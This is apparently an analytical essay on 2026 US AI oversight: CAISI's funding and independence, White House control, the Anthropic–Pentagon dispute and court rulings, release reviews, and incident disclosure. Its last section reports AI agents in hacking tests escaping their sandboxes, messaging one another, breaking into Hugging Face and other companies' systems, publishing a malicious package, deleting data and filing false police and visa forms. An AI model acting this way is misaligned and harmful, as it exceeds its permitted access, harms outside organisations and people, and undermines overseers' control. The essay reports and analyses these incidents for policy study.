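Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the same amount for each of the two previous years, but Egan and colleagues think the 2024 figure may have been closer to $6 million.

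| Budget or proposal | Amount |
|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 appropriation | $10 million |
| CAISI, 2026, including a federal loan | About $15 million |
| UK AISI, fiscal 2026 | $88 million |
| H.R. 9363, for CAISI | $20 million a year |
| Egan and colleagues' proposal for CAISI | $59.2 million a year |
| Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, expected AI investment in 2025 | Up to $320 billion |

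Estimates of the funding gap with Britain vary, probably because of the loan. Transformer counts it and puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press leaves it out and puts the ratio at eight to one. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

At the rate in the table's last row, the four companies would spend the equivalent of CAISI's annual appropriation in about 16 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, since building data centres costs far more than testing the models that run in them. CAISI's bigger problem is competing with the companies for people. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. CAISI has still attracted some very good people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment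 work at OpenAI.

Almost everyone involved says CAISI should have more money. Kratsios agreed that it would benefit, OpenAI has asked policymakers to strengthen it, and Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. Obernolte proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. According to Transformer, a House procedural rule also kept the bill's funding low by capping it at $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 technical experts hired outside the normal federal pay rules.

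The shortage may already affect the results. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI's testers may still have found some, since the companies may have left out its findings or CAISI may have kept them secret. But an office with a third of the staff is likely to find fewer flaws in the same few weeks.

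### Leadership and influence

In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer writes that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his resignation was confirmed on Monday 20 July. In November, CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing both jobs.

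Burns's removal is more telling than Fall's resignation because, whatever the motive, it showed staff that the White House could replace their director within a week. Officials resign for many reasons, so Fall's resignation alone is not evidence of political pressure.

CAISI also had little say in the summer's biggest decisions. Transformer describes it as having only a minor role when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's models and when officials delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. Fall's office seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and officials reportedly briefed him on its capabilities. But the outcome depended more on a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If this account is right, the GPT-5.6 delay is weaker evidence for oversight by expert testers than Altman's description suggested.

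### The halt in publications

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the June order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the report, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. CAISI was to continue testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials reportedly thought the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

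White House spokeswoman Liz Huston responded that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" involving numerous agencies. She did not confirm or deny the pause.

In a letter of 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the administration's security goals and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. He argued that public findings help outside researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The halt therefore drew criticism from beyond Trump's opponents and people who want strict regulation.

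Some reports still came out despite the pause. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July. It compared the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI also came out in July.

The administration's worry about misuse may justify keeping some findings secret, but it applies equally to a Chinese model that anyone can download. One possible explanation for publishing CAISI's report on such a model is that it reveals less, since anyone can test the model themselves. Another is that unflattering findings about Chinese models suit the administration better than unflattering ones about American models. The public record does not show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

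By 8 November, the Associated Press had reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director refused that month to hand over key documents about the voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement to settle Protect Democracy's lawsuit over them. Outsiders now have trouble learning what the testers find or what procedure they follow.

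### Closer to the White House

The White House's role in running CAISI grew in stages, starting in about April, when Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage it. On 12 October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the two men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made AI decisions.

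The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who remained anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI and instead pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and the risk report Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

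The sourcing for the November article is thin, but the October report drew partly on a White House official who defended the change, so the general direction is fairly well established even if the details are not. The informality is itself a problem because it makes it harder to find out who gave an instruction, or whether anyone did. If officials had openly transferred CAISI to the White House, Congress would know whom to question about a suppressed report.

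Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise CAISI's judgments or soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence has some force, because CAISI's formal place in the Commerce Department did not help it much in June. Testers may do more good by briefing the president's advisers before they decide than by publishing a careful report afterwards.

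The argument about money is weaker because Congress controls the appropriation. A testing body can also publish its findings and still have influence. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the British prime minister on AI, and the institute regularly publishes results about American models. Like CAISI, UK AISI has no regulatory powers, but its links across government give it more influence than CAISI has, according to Transformer. CAISI could try to combine influence with publishing if the White House let it publish.

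### The dispute over UK AISI's access

In September 2025, the American and British governments agreed to strengthen the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI. A year later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported on 24 September that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

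A senior administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said the request was justified "because they're American companies" and described it as existing policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic appears to have complied with the request when it withheld Mythos 5.1. Its announcement said it was working with the US government to give access to more domestic and international partners. Compliance explains the decision better than retaliation does, although the company may have had several reasons. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commented on the request.

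On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and would again let companies give UK AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of that report. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request.

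The request shows that officials were willing to postpone independent safety testing to keep control over who saw American technology first. Putting American security first is a legitimate aim for an American government, and each additional tester creates another place from which a model could leak. But if a company planned to release a model in 30 days and the American review took 21, UK AISI, the larger and better-funded tester, would have only nine days left.

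As with GPT-5.6, an informal request was apparently enough to change what a developer did. But this time the government used its influence to delay a safety test, and Anthropic's cooperation was not evidence that they shared a safety goal.

### Independence from whom?

A tester is independent of the companies if they cannot shape its findings through money, jobs or access to their models, and independent of the White House if political officials cannot shape them through appointments, budgets or control over publication. An external auditor under the accord might be free of White House control but still depend on the developer that pays its fees. CAISI depends more on the White House than on the developers, although it needs them too.

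| What CAISI needs | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|
| Money | Mainly Congress |
| A director | The commerce secretary and, in practice, the White House |
| Models to test | The developers |
| Freedom to publish | White House officials, at least since June 2026 |

Burns had worked at Anthropic, so someone worried about the company's influence might have welcomed his removal. But it also made CAISI more dependent on the White House, because the next director knew how quickly he could lose the job.

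CAISI depends on the companies mostly for access to their models. Egan and colleagues write that its success depends on good relations with developers, because developers share information only voluntarily. They mention one developer whose lawyers reportedly advised against helping the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, for fear of liability and regulation. CAISI therefore has a reason to avoid offending companies. White House support might help it get models, but would make it rely more on political officials. A legal right of access would make it less dependent on both.

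CAISI's staff do better on the independence test than CAISI itself. They found serious flaws in developers' products and, by Anthropic's account, had a higher opinion of Fable 5's original safeguards than their own department did. That suggests they exercise independent judgment, but the public learned of that opinion from Anthropic, which benefited from it. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding, but no law would prevent it, and officials have already replaced a director and reportedly stopped reports. CAISI therefore passes the test only partly for independence from the companies and fails it for independence from the White House.

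It also fails the disclosure test for American frontier models. Its July reports on Chinese models show that it can still publish useful work when officials let it, but they do not help anyone judge whether OpenAI or Anthropic fixed a dangerous flaw.

Secrecy makes the lack of independence more serious. In the release example, the company and the government both favoured a launch that the public would have refused. If CAISI's report of the risk never left the White House, members of Congress would have no official finding to cite in challenging the decision.

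## Disputes between the companies and the government

The largest dispute of 2026 reversed the roles in the release example, where the company wants to launch and the overseer may want it to wait. Anthropic insisted on limits to the military use of its models, and the Defense Department wanted it to drop them. The two sides also dealt with each other that year over a powerful hacking model, how officials reviewed new releases, and whether AI development should slow down. These cases are better evidence of their goals than joint statements are, because someone usually lost something by disagreeing.

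### Anthropic and the Defense Department

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department granted the company a Top Secret clearance while such limits were in force, after 18 months of vetting. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither see directly how the department used Claude nor enforce its terms by technical means.

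In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that a similar clause be added to all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made things possible that existing law "was not written to address".

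Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them and would never have a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs its product.

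Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though the Pentagon and some others had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so it could have ended the relationship without these measures. Under the ban, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, sent the company stop-work orders, though it is unclear whether they covered the evaluations.

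The procurement law that Hegseth first cited defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. In a four-page memo setting out the department's case, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, that it wanted a role in approving operational decisions, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The morning after the date on the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here", which officials would not usually write to a company they suspected of sabotage.

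Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. They reached opposite conclusions.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |
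| Did the government retaliate unlawfully? | Yes | No |
| Effect | Struck down this designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Left the other designation in place, so the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of military contracts |

Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, described the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. A model that has learned to refuse some requests might refuse one at a bad moment, even without a secret backdoor or any intervention by Anthropic. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

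But the government had conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the same argument would apply to the suppliers the Pentagon kept. The only remaining reason to treat Anthropic differently was distrust of the company. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the case, held that the government could not impose sweeping penalties "based principally on" Anthropic's criticism of the government's views.

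The courts also differed in how far they deferred to the military. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas was still concerned that the model was "unpredictable". Unpredictability was also Amodei's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons, but the judge and the company drew opposite conclusions about who should bear the consequences.

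The Pentagon has a better argument than the one in Michael's memo. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" of relying on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but it does little to justify stopping a uniform manufacturer from using Claude for its payroll.

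On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In mid-November the case was still open, and neither side had changed its position on the two prohibitions. Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

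Both sides of this dispute professed the same aims. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Taken at face value, his statement means the two limits would have restricted almost nothing the department wanted to do.

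The two sides disagree partly because "mass surveillance" can mean different things. If an agency lawfully bought the location records of millions of Americans and had Claude assemble a profile of each person, the department could say that this was legal, while Anthropic would call it mass surveillance. They also disagree about control. A clause permitting "all lawful uses" leaves the government to judge what the law allows, and Amodei complained that the law allows too much. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

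Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A company has reason to give a high estimate in a lawsuit, and Anthropic could not have known the full cost when it refused. But it refused even though Hegseth had told it what would follow, which is good evidence that it cared more about these two risks than about a large customer's goodwill.

Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. In a staff memo that The Information published, Amodei called the safety measures in that deal "safety theater". However, employees of both OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A customer with several suppliers can always turn to the one that sets the fewest conditions, and in this case the government was encouraging the race between developers.

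### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

While the lawsuits were under way, Anthropic held back a model that no law prevented it from selling, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations the model so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, later reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Although calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity, Anthropic's caution therefore had a sound basis.

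The government responded more warmly to Anthropic's Mythos model than the company's dispute with the Pentagon would suggest. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use the model, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, in talks that Anthropic described as "productive and constructive". According to news reports from about that time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and the NSA and NASA were starting to deploy it. Seven weeks earlier, Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Lin observed that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work this way with a company it considered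 an intolerable risk.

Anthropic's limited release of the model is the best example from 2026 of a developer and the government wanting the same outcome. Both wanted defenders to have the model before attackers did, and the June order later adopted a similar sequence, giving trusted partners access first. But the government was a customer as well as a protector of the public, so its eagerness to get the model does not prove that it shared Anthropic's reasons for withholding it from others.

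Access then widened in stages, and Anthropic lost sole control of it. In April the company chose the recipients through its own programme. In June it offered the successor, Mythos 5, to selected partners, until the Commerce Department's export controls took that model and Fable 5 offline. The department made its first concession on 26 June, when it cleared Mythos 5 for about 100 pre-approved American organisations, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a group of organisations in the United States that the federal government had approved, Newsday reported. By November, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for a later version, Mythos 5.2.

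Anthropic gave way on who chooses the partners, but it may not have minded much, because if an approved partner misused the model, the company could point out that officials had also vetted that partner. Foreign organisations had more reason to object. A European bank with vulnerable software benefits from early access to the model as much as an American one does, but it has to wait when the list is limited to American organisations.

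### Complaints about inconsistent reviews

In June, the Trump administration used export controls to force a commercial model off the market. The government wanted more caution than the company did, although ten days earlier Trump had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licence for new models.

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the alleged bypass essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one model that could do the same, and said that applying the standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called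 the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind, so Anthropic had no earlier case to show what the standard was.

If both models can help an attacker, officials may have been too lenient with GPT-5.5 rather than too strict with the other model. The comparison therefore does not show whether the government was right, but it is fair to ask why officials acted against only one of them.

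OpenAI's case followed two weeks later. Sobhan (2026) reported the two cases together in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, but they differ considerably.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| How | A binding export-control directive | A request |
| Restriction | No access for foreign nationals, so Anthropic switched the models off for everyone | About 20 partners at first, with the government approving each customer |
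| Time until general access | 19 days, for Fable 5 | 13 days |

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect limits this severe, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both companies disliked the case-by-case approach and pressed the administration to write down a procedure. They wanted different procedures. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set in statute and "grounded in technical facts". OpenAI said that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending against cyberattacks.

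Regulated companies nearly always ask for clearer and quicker reviews, so the complaints alone prove little. Some of the difference in treatment was also reasonable. Fable 5 was already public, and officials had seen a demonstration of someone bypassing its safeguards, whereas they could still limit GPT-5.6 before most people had it.

The end of the Fable 5 case gives the complaints more weight. By 27 June, other agencies had concluded that the model could safely return, but it still needed the agreement of the NSA and the Pentagon, which was fighting Anthropic in court. Axios credited Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, with helping to defuse the conflict. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the two weeks of work were meant to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That condition is much vaguer than resisting a particular attack,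 and engineers could not test for it.

Inconsistent reviews can also weaken safety directly, because a developer that expects a similar risk of being shut down whatever it does has less reason to spend money on safeguards. Suppose a forced shutdown would cost a developer $1 billion. If reviews are erratic, the chance of a shutdown might be 25% with weak safeguards and 20% with strong ones, so stronger safeguards would save the company an expected $50 million. If reviewers reliably told weak safeguards from strong ones, the chances might be 60% and 5%, and the expected saving would be $550 million.

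Both companies complied, so the government got what it wanted in the short run. But its caution caused problems that its own officials would recognise. When Fable 5 became unavailable, developers' automated work stopped partway through, and companies rushed to switch to other models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

### The argument over slowing down

By September, Amodei and the leaders of other AI companies publicly supported slowing AI development, but President Trump would not accept that much restraint. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press article *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). This disagreement was more fundamental than the one over Fable 5. Trump denied that there was a danger that justified slowing down, whereas Anthropic and the Commerce Department had agreed that criminals might misuse a model and differed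 on how likely that was.

Even if every developer wants a slowdown, antitrust authorities may treat an agreement between competitors to hold back a product as a cartel. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said safety work does not have to wait for a waiver.

Each may be right about a different activity. Two companies can probably share research on detecting deception in models with little legal risk, since no customers lose anything by it. An agreement that neither company will release a model before March carries more legal risk, because it directly limits what people can buy. Altman's position holds up well for sharing research but poorly for agreeing to delay releases. It also suited a company that wanted to keep releasing models, though that does not make it insincere.

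A lawsuit soon gave Amodei's worry some support. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI. They claimed that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Filing the claim does not prove it, and executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily agreed on anything. Even so, a company lawyer who read the complaint would probably advise the chief executive to say less about slowing down, and certainly not to discuss dates with a rival.

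The government could reduce this fear fairly easily by issuing guidance on which conversations between companies are legally safe. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published answers from antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would not give companies a general licence to collude, and an administration that wanted developers to coordinate on safety would have little reason to refuse it.

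Trump's tone softened during the autumn, as he moved from denying AI's risks to ranking them below competition with China. He announced the Super Intelligence Force in October, and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

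The developers also shifted their position. Eleven days after the subscribers sued, the companies signed the accord, which includes no commitment to slow down. Perhaps that was the most they could get from the president. Calling for a slowdown may also have been easy because the government was sure to refuse. Amodei's request for a waiver is slightly stronger evidence of sincerity than the speeches, because a waiver would have removed the best excuse for not reaching an agreement. The leading companies would also gain from any slowdown that kept smaller rivals from catching up.

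### Can partners quarrel and still share aims?

Officials and executives could answer that partners often quarrel. A hospital's surgeons and safety officer argue about procedures even though both want the patients to live. Such arguments are about facts or methods, and better evidence can settle them.

The Fable 5 dispute fits this description reasonably well. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a bypass was, Anthropic built a safeguard against it, and the government lifted its controls. The release of Mythos Preview fits even better because the government mostly welcomed what Anthropic did. The September argument didn't fit until Trump stopped dismissing the risk. Even then it fit only partly, because testing a model can't show how much danger is worth accepting to stay ahead of China.

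The Pentagon dispute does not fit at all. No experiment could have settled who should decide which surveillance is acceptable. Evidence that Claude was unreliable in combat would have supported Anthropic's limit on weapons, but Hegseth had already called the company's concerns understandable and demanded that it drop the limits anyway. If Lin is right, the government then punished its partner for disagreeing in public. The appeals court found otherwise, so this point remains open, but even in that court's view, the Pentagon treated a safety restriction as a threat to national security.

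Neither side has consistently wanted more caution than the other. Anthropic wanted more caution than the Pentagon in February, the Commerce Department wanted more than Anthropic in June, and several developers wanted more than Trump in September. These disputes are evidence against both the assumption that companies always push for speed and officials for safety, and the claim that everyone is moving together.

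Each side, however, worried more about what others might do with power than about what it might do itself. Anthropic was strictest about military use of its models, while officials were strictest about use by the companies' customers. In September, officials also wanted to decide when a foreign institute could test the models. The calls for a slowdown are a partial exception, because the developers making them offered to restrain themselves, but only if their rivals did the same. If this pattern is general, neither side can safely stand in for the public, and an overseer of frontier AI would need to examine the government's uses of it as well as the companies' releases.

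Anthropic was involved in all of these disputes, so they are weaker evidence about Google, Meta or Microsoft. Those companies may agree with the government more often, or settle their disagreements quietly. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid works because regulators penalize companies that take too little care. The Pentagon instead penalized a company that refused to remove a safeguard, and a rival could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to insist on one.

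The dispute may also affect how frankly companies talk to the government. Michael, who wrote the memo calling Anthropic hostile, is in charge of building the new incident-reporting system, so Anthropic will have to decide how much to tell him when something goes wrong.

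## How companies and the government responded to security incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during safety tests. The companies had to decide how much to disclose, and to whom, months before officials planned any reporting system. Disclosure could lead to lawsuits, investigations and doubts about products they were selling, so their response is better evidence about their goals than their cooperation with a routine evaluation.

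### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off. The models ran as agents, which take actions on a computer instead of only writing answers, and were supposed to stay inside sealed test environments. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, and agents that got stuck found ways onto the internet, left messages for one another and searched other companies' systems for the answers. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released broadly that week, played a smaller part.

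The dates below come from that post and from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet, and an internal OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a test whose agents are misusing OpenAI's internal systems. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the compromised service offline |
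| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

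Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it responded quickly, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. But by 20 July, nine days had passed since the break-in began, and about 55 since an internal team first saw agents on the internet. If staff had stopped the tests on 27 June and not resumed them, the tests would have ended two weeks before the break-in.

Axios headlined its 2026 report *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and OpenAI conceded that some of these missed signals should have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI said the leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant the agents' messages were, which suggests poor internal communication more than concealment. A frank conversation between those leaders and officials in early July might not have helped, because the leaders did not yet understand the problem.

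OpenAI also had little chance of keeping the incident secret. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI system in their evidence. Even a company that cared only about its reputation might well have disclosed its role.

In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) thanked Hugging Face for its help and said it had reported the software flaw to the vendor. Neither that post nor the August post mentions telling a government agency, though OpenAI may have done so privately. OpenAI also presented its findings at the Black Hat conference, where Alm spoke 16 days after the July announcement about working closely with the companies.

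OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI does not attribute any of these changes to a government request. It released GPT-6 Astra eight days after publishing the technical report.

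A pre-release government review like the one the June order offers would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model.

### Anthropic searches its own records

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The tests came from Irregular, an outside company. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

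One model got into a real company's database. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real.

Anthropic later found a fourth break-in and, in late September, a different kind of incident, in which Claude had misused ordinary public websites.

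| Incident | When it occurred | When Anthropic noticed | When it told those affected | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it had not yet reached one organisation | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |
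| 20 false visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October, without naming the State Department |

The police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" on a form about an unsolved murder and left the name and contact fields empty. The tip went to a spam folder (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*). If detectives had read it, they might have spent time on it or suspected an innocent person. The model also submitted visa applications through a public form, but the State Department did not process any of them.

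Anthropic took much longer to notice these incidents than to report them. In July it took three days to start telling the affected organisations and six to tell the public, but the earliest of those break-ins had happened about three months before. The fourth went unnoticed for at least six months. The police waited 81 days, perhaps one or two weeks of them after Anthropic had found the tip. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the date the company notified them. Fortune reported that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

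Still, Anthropic's July disclosure is better evidence of good faith than OpenAI's. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the break-ins, so it could have said nothing with a fairly small risk of discovery. It looked for problems and published what it found within a week.

Anthropic's July account of the incidents turned out to be too favourable. It had described them as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, because Claude had kept stating that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also revealed that one model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, whereas the July post had mentioned only the theft of credentials and access to a database. The company said it had wanted to disclose quickly but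 should not have made such strong claims.

Anthropic published unflattering numbers with the correction. In a simulated test with a similar trap, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. But an official who had read only the July post would have worried mainly about a badly configured test, even though part of the problem was the behaviour of a model that Anthropic was already supplying to selected partners. Someone with access to the evidence needs to check prompt reports like this, and METR cannot make a company act on its findings.

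### What Anthropic changed

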